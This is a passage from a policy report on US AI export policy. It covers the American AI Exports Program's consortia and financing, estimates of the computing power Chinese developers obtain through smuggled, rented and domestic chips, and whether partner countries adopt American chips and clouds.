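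The episode is also a poor experiment because Americans and foreigners lost and regained Fable 5 at the same time, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Mythos 5 offers a better test because American institutions regained it while foreign partners were still waiting. Researchers could check whether those partners later renewed their contracts as often as the Americans did.

What the order did change is the risk a sensible buyer has to plan for. Imagine a European company that would lose $100,000 for every day without its American model and expects an 18-day cutoff once every five years:

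$100,000 × 18 ÷ 5 = $360,000 a year

A tested backup costing $200,000 a year would be worth buying, but the company would have no reason to use it on ordinary days if the American model performed better.

Satellite navigation followed this pattern. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo. Europeans kept using GPS, and many phones now use both systems. When Lutnick partly relaxed the licence requirements on 26 June, he likewise reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" them, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

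If AI buyers behave the same way, American companies could keep most of their foreign revenue while the US government loses much of its leverage, because a customer with a working backup has less to fear from a cutoff.

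## Promoting American AI abroad: the AI Exports Program

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, another part of the department was taking applications from companies that wanted help selling American AI abroad. The application deadline was 30 June, the day Lutnick lifted the order.

Those companies were applying to the American AI Exports Program, the main part of the government's effort to promote American AI. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export promotion agency, runs the program. The department selects groups of companies, called consortia, that can together supply everything a customer needs, from chips to finished applications. American officials then recommend these "full-stack" packages to foreign buyers.

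### From the executive order to 33 consortia

President Trump ordered the programme on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14320 to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from US adversaries. According to IFP, the Commerce Department was due to invite proposals by 21 October. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* explains that the department instead spent that autumn asking for comments. It opened applications on 1 April 2026, more than five months late.

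Companies submitted 78 applications to the program, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials said this exceeded their expectations, but former Commerce officials had expected far more, according to a Politico report cited in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an article from the Berlin think tank GPPi.

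The department had planned to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days. On that schedule, a company that filed a complete application on the last day would have had an answer by about 19 September. The department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. By then it was calling the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence".

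Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, because several lead more than one. The leaders include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). Armada (2026), an AI infrastructure company, announced its selection as a "priority team leader" the same day. Companies the department turns down can revise and resubmit their proposals.

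These first consortia offer standing packages and could apply without having a buyer. A second route, which opened on 30 November, is for groups that form to win a specific foreign deal. These groups have to supply only the layers that the deal requires.

### What a package must contain

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out five layers. Every standing package must cover all five, though a customer can buy just some of them.

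| Layer | Examples | Main rule on suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, networking, cloud services | At least 51% US content by value normally satisfies officials |
| Data | Tools for collecting, cleaning and labelling data | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Models | Large general models or specialised ones | Owner at least 51% American, with exceptions |
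| Security | Protection for models and data | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Applications | Software for hospitals, schools, banks or governments | No supplier from a country of concern |

"Countries of concern" are those on a list in US defence law, including China. A supplier counts as coming from one if it is headquartered there or majority-owned by owners from there. The consortium's lead company must be American and cannot have a foreign parent.

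The hardware test could be hard to meet, because US content means value from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts and related services. Suppose a package contains $100 million of hardware, including $60 million of chips made in Taiwan. If none of the chips' value counts as American, US content cannot exceed 40 percent. Officials might credit some of the chips' value to American design, and they can approve a package that fails the test if they think it serves the national interest.

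Foreign companies can join a consortium, but they can be the main hardware supplier or provide the AI models only in their own country, as "national champions". GPPi's example is Mistral, a French AI developer, which could provide the models in a package for France. A package can also include a foreign developer's open-weight model if an American company deploys and supports it, so Mistral's open models could apparently go to other countries too. No package can include Chinese open-weight models.

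The Commerce Secretary selects packages after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the White House science office. Officials consider whether each package meets the rules, serves the order's goals, and is sound on national security and cybersecurity, but they don't use a scoring system. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *FAQs*, one possible reason for refusal is that someone connected with a consortium member is under criminal investigation for breaking export controls.

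### What companies get if they are selected

Selection is not a contract, and no foreign buyer has to choose a selected package. It makes a consortium eligible for four kinds of help, which officials give when they think it is in the US interest:

- **Diplomatic support.** Officials introduce the companies to foreign governments and can lobby for them on particular deals.
- **Promotion.** Officials can present the package at government events.
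- **Priority licence review.** BIS can consider the consortium's export licence applications sooner.
- **Referral for finance.** Officials send requests for loans, guarantees or insurance to the federal agencies that provide them.

BIS can still refuse the licence, and the finance agencies still apply their own lending rules. The department can also support companies outside the programme.

Priority licence review links US export promotion to US export controls. It helps a consortium more if the chips will be sold to local owners than if American companies will own them, because the November 2026 rule exempts American companies from its licence requirement for countries such as Malaysia and Brazil.

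The Bureau of Industry and Security published that rule the same week Commerce named the consortia. Two of the five countries the rule singles out, Brazil and Indonesia, are among those where IFP most wants the United States to promote American AI.

### How much the government can lend

Two agencies would provide most of the financing. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) guarantees loans to foreign buyers of American goods, which lowers the interest rates buyers pay. The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) lends money and insures investors against political risks such as war or the seizure of their property.

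IFP puts the DFC's capacity at $205 billion. Together the two agencies can commit about $305 billion over six years:

$305 billion ÷ 6 ≈ $51 billion a year

Forecasts put AI investment by the largest American cloud companies at $650 billion in 2026 alone, almost 13 times the agencies' $51 billion. That money also has to cover every other industry the agencies support, from transport to energy. EXIM's leaders have suggested they might spend all of the bank's remaining $100 billion on energy and critical minerals, which would leave only the DFC's share, about $34 billion a year.

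The government therefore cannot pay for the world's AI data centres, but it may be able to help American suppliers win particular deals. If a Kenyan company borrowed $200 million to buy American equipment, and an EXIM guarantee cut its interest rate from 9 to 6 percent (invented figures), it would save $6 million in the first year. The guarantee may cost the US government little if the company repays the loan. The saving could make an American offer competitive with a cheaper one from China.

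Smaller sums can help at an earlier stage. The US Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies, and IFP cites the agency's finding that each dollar it spent in fiscal year 2024 generated $231 in American exports. But some of those exports might have happened without a study, so the ratio probably overstates the agency's effect.

### From application to sale: Salesforce

Salesforce, an American business software company, leads one of the 33 consortia. According to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*, its package runs on Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud system. Informatica's software manages the data, and customers use the Agentforce platform to run AI agents on models from Salesforce or other companies.

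In its application, Salesforce had to describe all five layers, name its target markets and explain how the package would serve US interests. The department has selected the package, so it is now on what officials call a "menu" for foreign buyers.

Suppose Indonesia's tax ministry wants AI agents to answer taxpayers' questions. An American trade official in Jakarta shows the ministry the menu and introduces it to Salesforce. The ministry already has suitable computers, so it asks only for the models and the application. It holds a tender, in which Salesforce may have to compete with Microsoft, a Chinese company and an Indonesian one.

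If the ministry runs the service from an American company's existing data centre, nobody has to export chips. But if Indonesian law requires the data to stay in the country and there is no spare capacity there, somebody will have to install more chips. If an Indonesian company will own them, the consortium could ask BIS to review the licence application sooner. The ministry could also seek an EXIM guarantee if it had to borrow. If the ministry then chose Salesforce, the two would sign an ordinary commercial contract.

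The programme would deserve less credit if the ministry was already talking to Salesforce before the meeting in Jakarta, because the official's introduction may then have added little. Salesforce says governments in more than 30 countries already use its technology.

### Pax Silica and deals between governments

The Exports Program helps American companies find customers. A separate State Department partnership, Pax Silica, helps the United States and its partners build and protect their supply chains for chips, critical minerals and other goods that AI depends on. Its members include Germany and the European Union, which joined in June 2026.

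In August the State Department announced plans to spend up to $50 million, subject to work with Congress, on a digital system that would verify where goods come from so that trusted shipments between partners can move faster, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The first trial will be with Panama's ports and customs authorities. About 3 percent of the world's maritime trade passes through the Panama Canal.

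Such records could help exporters and customs officers spot false paperwork, but they would not show who uses a chip after it arrives, which was the main question about Megaspeed.

The largest chip deals have come from direct negotiations between governments, as in the Gulf. On 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). American companies' data centres in Qatar will get up to 200,000, and the rest will go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company. The department announced the deal a week after naming the 33 consortia, but did not present it as part of the Exports Program.

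### Would the deals have happened anyway?

American companies already sell a lot of AI abroad. IFP reports that in 2025 they accounted for more than half of investment in AI data centres outside the United States. This is the basis of the main criticism of the programme. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Just Security, May 2026), Winter-Levy and Tawil support the programme's goal but fear that officials will mostly take credit for deals that companies would have made anyway.

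They want officials to ask whether federal support actually changes the outcome, a test they call additionality. It can be written as:

added value = V × (p₁ − p₀)

V is the value of the deal, p₁ is the chance it goes ahead with government help, and p₀ is the chance without it. The table compares two invented deals.

| | Data centre in an allied country | Smaller system in a contested market |
| --- | --- | --- |
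| Value of the deal | $1 billion | $300 million |
| Chance without help | 90% | 20% |
| Chance with help | 95% | 50% |
| Average value added by the help | $50 million | $90 million |
| Average value of signed contracts | $950 million | $150 million |

Government help does more good in the contested market, but officials who count signed contracts will prefer the allied country. The Commerce Department already reports its other promotional work this way. In October 2026 it announced more than $383 billion in deals "won through" government advocacy across all industries since January 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals*, 2026). That total does not separate the deals that officials made possible from those they merely supported.

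Winter-Levy and Tawil also complain that the department named no priority countries and explained its four selection criteria in fewer than 70 words. Companies therefore have to guess what officials want. GPPi adds that such loose criteria leave room for favouritism.

US government backing could put some buyers off. Many governments want American technology without seeming dependent on Washington, and an official American label makes a deal easier for opponents to attack. Winter-Levy and Tawil point to France, which hosted its national health data on Microsoft's cloud. After years of controversy over whether the US government could get access to the data, France switched to a domestic supplier.

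One proposal to fix the program is to focus it on its route for single deals. Companies would have to name the obstacle blocking a sale and explain how the government could remove it. In a few important cases, officials would ask a foreign government what it needs, invite American companies to compete, and finance whichever eligible bid that government chose.

This would be a better use of limited money, but Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge that deals needing government help are also the most likely to fail, since companies may be avoiding them for good reason. For example, IFP notes that a one-gigawatt data centre Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya has reportedly stalled. IFP recommends measuring how soon data centres open, how much customers use them and whether they renew their contracts.

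### Which markets, partners and models

Most of the programme's outside advisers would focus it on countries where American and Chinese companies are competing. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) calls these "swing markets" and recommends spending public money only on exports that private companies would not otherwise have delivered. IFP suggests focusing on Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and would avoid subsidising sales in the EU, where American companies are already strong.

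FDD (2025) would give more weight to close allies, particularly Japan and South Korea, so that their forces and America's can share AI tools for surveillance and reconnaissance. By that reasoning, a sale to South Korea could be worthwhile even if it took no business from China, though a defence agreement might allow the same sharing without an export programme.

Omaar (2025), of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, thinks the department should list its commercial and strategic priorities separately and not automatically favour countries that appear on both lists. Helping one country with a large market and another with great strategic importance may achieve more than helping two that are moderately strong in both respects. Omaar also warned the government not to make companies use the programme to sell abroad. The department has followed that advice, since companies can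 still export AI without joining a consortium.

CNAS and Omaar both want allied companies to take part. CNAS would admit companies from selected treaty allies if those countries offered American companies similar treatment. Omaar proposes that in regions where Chinese open models are gaining users, the United States and France jointly promote the open-weight models that Nvidia and Mistral have developed together. The open-weight rule in the call for proposals seems to allow this if an American company deploys and supports the models.

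Omaar and CNAS disagree about "sovereign AI", the wish of many governments to control their own AI systems. Omaar sees it mainly as protectionism and would exclude countries that favour their own companies. CNAS would try to meet these governments' concerns. Its researchers Scanlon and Chilukuri propose carefully tested open-weight models, local partners and stronger protection for sensitive data, according to Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight*. The CNAS approach seems more likely to win over swing markets, because many of the governments that most want independence could otherwise turn to China. But the United States has less leverage over a country that can run an open-weight model on its own computers.

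CNAS also argues that selling advanced chips to China could make it harder to promote American AI in other countries. China makes too few advanced chips to meet its own needs, so it has few to export. If the United States sells China large numbers of H200s, Chinese companies can use those at home and send more Chinese chips abroad. If H200s take customers from Chinese chips inside China, as supporters of the sales hope, the displaced chips could end up competing with the Exports Program's packages in Brazil or Indonesia.

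### The administration's case and the first project

Officials present the programme as good for the economy and national security. Lutnick said it would strengthen ties with allies, and William Kimmitt, who heads the International Trade Administration, said it would help ensure that the world's AI infrastructure rests on "American technology, standards, and values". Both statements appear in the agency's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026).

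There are also practical arguments for it. A government with little technical expertise may prefer buying one vetted package over signing separate contracts for chips, models and security, and Chinese companies already sell such bundles. American companies also know more than officials about where customers want to buy, which is a reason to let the companies choose the markets.

The call for proposals also partly addresses Winter-Levy and Tawil's argument. Officials said they would favour markets where buyers are choosing between technology from the US and from a country of concern, and where US help could affect the choice. This is close to an additionality test, though officials can ignore it.

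The first project that the government marketed as part of the programme was an AI data centre in South Korea. Winter-Levy and Tawil see it as a sign that the programme will support deals that need no help, since South Korea is a close ally with a sophisticated technology industry and established American suppliers. The government was promoting the project months before it selected any consortia, so the benefits of selection cannot explain the deal, although American diplomats may have helped in other ways. By early December 2026, the 33 consortia had been available for less than three weeks, which is very little time for a foreign government to choose a supplier and sign a contract.

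## How much computing power restricted users still obtain

Promoting American AI in Indonesia does little to keep computing power from high-risk users in China. Steering also depends on the second premise, that those users find it hard to replace what the United States refuses them. Around the start of 2026, Chinese developers could use computing power equivalent to about 3 million H100s, more than half of it from chips that were smuggled or rented abroad. Five American cloud companies owned nearly five times that total.

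Like TPP, these figures compare only arithmetic.

### Chips smuggled into China

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The study used news reports and a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who gave figures claimed an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per listing for individual cards. Taken at face value, the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. But sellers can exaggerate, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

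Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, extended this estimate to 2025 with a simulation that drew random values for each uncertain quantity 200,000 times. The median was equivalent to 240,000 H100 chips until US prosecutors announced the Super Micro case, which raised it to 312,000. The estimate is not very solid, since one case moved it by 30 percent.

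The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first adds up alleged diversions and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000 H100s. The second multiplies the likely number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gives 700,000. Combining the two gives 660,000.

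| Estimate | Period | Median | Range | Main source of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Sellers' claims about their stock |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100s | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Reliance on CNAS's figure and a few large cases |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100s | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Unknown share of smuggling that nobody detects |

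The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch based its count of sales on CNAS's method, so a mistake about Chinese sellers would affect all three.

Customs records are a more independent check on estimates of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy 128,000 H100s at CSIS's price of $25,000 each. The two countries may have recorded some legitimate shipments differently, but the gap is large enough to make the lowest estimates of smuggling hard to believe.

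### Why prosecutions cannot give the total

The Super Micro case is by far the largest US prosecution. Prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100s. In the indictment, they specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. No court had tested these claims when Epoch published its list of cases in April 2026.

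Other US cases are much smaller. The Hao Global case led to a plea deal, and Epoch lists 1,776 H100s as having probably reached China, worth about $44 million at $25,000 each. Prosecutors have also brought cases involving ALX Solutions, with about 1,600 H100s, and Janford Realtor, with 400 older A100s. Two larger cases on Epoch's list arose in Singapore, one involving a company called Aperia and about $250 million of chips, and the other a man named Li Ming and about $140 million of chips.

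Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions, which totals about 282,000 H100s. Megaspeed's share is the difference between the number of chips it imported and the number Nvidia later counted. If the uncounted chips turn out to be in a warehouse in Malaysia, the total would fall by almost 40 percent.

The list can also be far too short. Investigators miss some schemes, and others they have found but not yet announced. Suppose 150,000 H100s on the list really did reach China. The true total then depends on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect:

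- at 80 percent: 150,000 ÷ 0.80 = 187,500
- at 25 percent: 150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000
- at 10 percent: 150,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5 million

Epoch considers this whole range plausible and uses 25 percent as its median, partly because that is close to estimated detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This is a reasonable guess, but studying known cases in more detail can't reveal how many remain unknown. More prosecutions next year could mean that smuggling has grown or that enforcement has improved.

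### Computing rented abroad

Restricted users appear to get more computing power by renting chips than by smuggling them. In ChinaTalk, Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies had access to chips abroad equivalent to about 1.03 million H100s, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. He added up known projects and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. He asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese customers, but none would tell him.

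Most of the known capacity is in Southeast Asia:

- **ByteDance** uses a cluster with Oracle in Johor, the largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate. It has also worked with a company called Aolani Cloud.
- **Alibaba** used Nvidia chips in another Johor data centre, which Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix operated on its behalf, according to a *New York Times* report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).
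- **Tencent** has projects in the region but has left some prepaid computing contracts since the November 2026 rule, according to the Chinese blogger 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*.
- **Moonshot**, the developer of Kimi K3, dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia in the week BIS announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. It had also reportedly looked for capacity in Europe, as Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, describes.

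The $150 million in the Indonesian deal would pay to rent about 2,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year at the late-November price of $7.19 an hour each. That is roughly 12 times what a data centre can now provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

Chinese companies seem able to use these chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts this because signals take time to travel between China and the data centre. Chips in a training cluster have to exchange data with one another very quickly, but the engineers giving them instructions can be thousands of kilometres away. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the signal delay.

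### China's own chips

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had sold enough of their own chips to match the computing power of about 904,000 H100s, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei made more than three quarters of this total, and Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu made most of the rest. The main uncertainty is whether the chips perform as well in practice as their makers advertise.

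Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. That is about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million for 2026, but each Huawei chip does only about a seventh as much arithmetic as an Nvidia chip. In computing power, Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

One reason is that US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot make transistors as small as TSMC can. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

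For now, high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei more. Epoch's estimate for 2026 breaks down by where the memory comes from:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Slower types of memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 510,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |

About a third of Huawei's chips depend on stockpiled foreign memory, which Epoch expects to run out this year. Some of Huawei's earlier chips also contained processors made by TSMC. These chips count as backfill, but their foreign components are leakage.

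If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it might produce around 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, that share would rise to only about 11 percent.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, McGuire argues that this shortfall is a reason to keep the controls tight. He calculates that 3 million H200s would exceed Chinese output until 2028 or 2029. Companies had asked BIS to let them sell China 3.4 million chips, so approving these requests could in principle have given Chinese developers more than their own industry will for years.

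### All the sources on one scale

| Source of computing power | H100s | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese chips | 900,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Total | 3.05 million | |

The smuggling figure comes from Epoch and the others come from ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk uses a lower figure for smuggling, which makes its total 2.8 million. Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino worked out how many chips China would need to train and run its models and got almost the same number.

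At the end of 2025, the world had AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of that, or about 14.2 million, according to Epoch AI. Some of these chips also appear in the table, because Epoch AI counts chips by owner, not by user. Oracle's chips in Johor, for example, count as American even if ByteDance is using them.

Counting by location avoids this problem. In the table, the chips inside China add up to about 2 million, or 10 percent of the world total. Epoch's study of customs records also puts China's share of the computing power installed since 2022 at about 10 percent, compared with 72 percent for the United States.

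China's largest sites are small by American standards too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The totals are also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone were equivalent to 2 million H100s, or two thirds of everything in the table.

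### What the controls actually denied

The formula for effective denial, D(1 − L − B), reduces the chips withheld (D) by the shares lost to leakage (L) and backfill (B). Backfill was larger than leakage in the invented example, but the estimates above suggest that leakage has been larger in practice.

D is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. Suppose it is 4 million H100s, a fifth of the world's stock. Smuggled and rented chips come to about 1.69 million, or 42 percent of that. China would have made some of its own chips anyway, so suppose that half of them, about 450,000, replace American ones. Then B is 11 percent:

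4,000,000 × (1 − 0.42 − 0.11) ≈ 1.9 million

The table shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions. The first column of results uses the lowest leakage estimates and assumes no backfill. The last column uses the highest leakage estimates and counts every Chinese chip as a replacement.

| Chips withheld | Lowest leakage, no backfill | Middle estimates | Highest leakage, full backfill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
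| 2 million | 1.1 million (56%) | None | None |
| 4 million | 3.1 million (78%) | 1.9 million (47%) | None |
| 6 million | 5.1 million (85%) | 3.9 million (64%) | 1.5 million (25%) |

The first row is probably too low. Huang's estimate of a $50 billion Chinese market would mean about 2 million H100s in a single year at CSIS's price, and the controls had been in place for more than three years. The outer columns are also unlikely, because every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction. My best reading of the table is about half, but the plausible range runs from a quarter to four fifths.

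Stopping all rental would deny restricted users more computing power than stopping all smuggling. With 4 million chips withheld, ending smuggling would raise the number effectively denied from 1.9 million to 2.5 million, while ending rental would raise it to 2.9 million. The November 2026 rule won't stop all rental, because it allows small rentals and does not cover data centres in the United States. Some customers who lose access to rented chips may also turn to smugglers.

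### Are Chinese developers short of computing power?

Statements by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, suggest that the company is short of computing power. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he told investors in July 2026, according to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports that he put DeepSeek's computing power at roughly 20,000 H100s.

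A founder raising money has a reason to emphasise a shortage that money could fix. But Liang was speaking in private, and DeepSeek paused its next funding round after his comments leaked, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The company has also behaved as if it were short of chips. In November it reportedly limited daily use and cut off long conversations for people who don't pay (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*).

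A company with 20,000 H100s can still train a strong model, but the shortage of chips limits how many ideas it can try and how many people can use the result. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that Kimi K3 needed about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations for its main training run. On the assumptions used earlier for the AI Diffusion Rule, 20,000 H100s could do that in about 35 days. But Cunningham thinks the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing a new model requires, because developers also have to test designs and train smaller versions. The whole project would then take at least 175 days, with no chips left to serve customers.

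The November rule seems to have made computing power harder for Chinese companies to get. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said both rented and owned computing power were constrained and the company's next model might take longer, according to TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026). This is fairly good evidence, since Tencent had little to gain from telling shareholders about a delay. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly and return to its previous pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

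The Business Times cites unnamed people who say Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, could take a year or more between models if it loses all its computing power abroad. Z.ai has already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, though not mainly because of the chip rule. One source partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The chip rule could now delay the release until 2027.

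### Do strong Chinese models show that the controls failed?

Chinese developers have kept releasing competitive models through four years of controls, which is the best argument that the controls don't work. The clearest example is LongCat 2.0, which the delivery company Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, with no Nvidia hardware. Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible, although outsiders cannot verify it.

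This approach has limits. LongCat performs at about the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and training on Chinese chips is slow. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's best chips would take about 49 days to complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's, while 50,000 GB300s could theoretically do it in about five. He concludes that the controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they build models rather than whether they can.

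Although Kimi K3 is a stronger model, it is weaker evidence against the controls. If Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to its development, its success shows that the controls leaked and is little evidence of what Moonshot could have done without those chips. Moonshot has also relied on distillation. It turned to models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Learning from American models lets a developer follow them with less computing power, but doesn't necessarily let it overtake them.

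The controls have left Chinese companies with much less computing power than their American rivals, but the companies have used efficient designs, rented chips and distillation to stay closer to those rivals than you would expect from the difference in chips.

How close is harder to say. In the government tests, Kimi K3 got about 60 percent as far through a simulated attack as the leading closed models. Estimates in months are less reliable. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, against DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six. At the British tests' rate of progress, a nine-month lead would be worth:

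6^(9/18) ≈ 2.4

The leading model would complete about 2.4 times as many steps, compared with 1.8 times for a six-month lead.

Experts told AFP that tighter controls may also speed up Chinese chipmaking (*US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Lau expects Chinese suppliers to take over more of the work of running models, but Epoch's memory forecasts suggest that they will struggle to replace Nvidia for training before the end of the decade.

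Moonshot's next release will be an early test of its warning about losing computing power abroad. The company announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, so its usual schedule would bring Kimi K4 in January 2027. A delay until mid-2027 would fit the warning, though better defences against distillation could cause the same delay.

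## Whether partner countries adopted American AI or looked elsewhere

Moonshot dropped its deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, but any Indonesian company with enough chips can still download Moonshot's Kimi K3 and run it, almost certainly on American chips. Whether that would count as adopting American AI depends on what adoption means, because a country can buy American chips, use American clouds or models, or build on American software without doing all of these.

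The third premise of steering, that buyers who pass the screening still prefer the American offer, mainly concerns chips and cloud services. The fifth premise, that adoption brings lasting benefits, depends at least as much on models and software, because people use those every day.

### Whose chips

Epoch AI's study of customs records implies that about 18 percent of the computing power installed since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. At the end of 2025, the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If the same share held then, those countries had the equivalent of about 3.6 million.

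An older Epoch AI count, from May 2025, put the United States' share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about three quarters and China's at 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for everyone else. The rest of the world may not have doubled its share between the two counts, because the older one added up known clusters while the newer one follows trade. Trade records also contain errors. Juniewicz describes a gap between Chinese and Malaysian records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, which suggests that some chips entered Malaysia legally and left unrecorded.

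Nvidia designed the chips that provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute that publishes a yearly index of AI. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and Huawei has a small but growing share.

Sales by region are a poor guide to where chips go. In Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore brought in 18 percent of revenue, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent. Nvidia's sales by type of customer are more useful. In the quarter to October 2026, the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products and all other customers bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to the second group had grown 195 percent in a year. Total data-centre sales grew 110 percent,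 so sales to the largest cloud companies must have grown about 71 percent:

- all data-centre sales a year earlier: 107.6 ÷ 2.10 ≈ $51.2 billion
- other customers a year earlier: 47.5 ÷ 2.95 ≈ $16.1 billion
- largest cloud companies a year earlier: 51.2 − 16.1 = $35.1 billion
- their growth: 60.1 ÷ 35.1 ≈ 1.71

Smaller cloud companies and other businesses are therefore buying chips faster than the largest cloud companies. Some of these buyers are in partner countries, but many are American, so the figure shows strong demand but not how much of it is foreign.

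### Whose clouds

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on clouds. It uses public information to identify the operators of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. Operators matter because a government can often give orders to its own companies abroad.

| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of total value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
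| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
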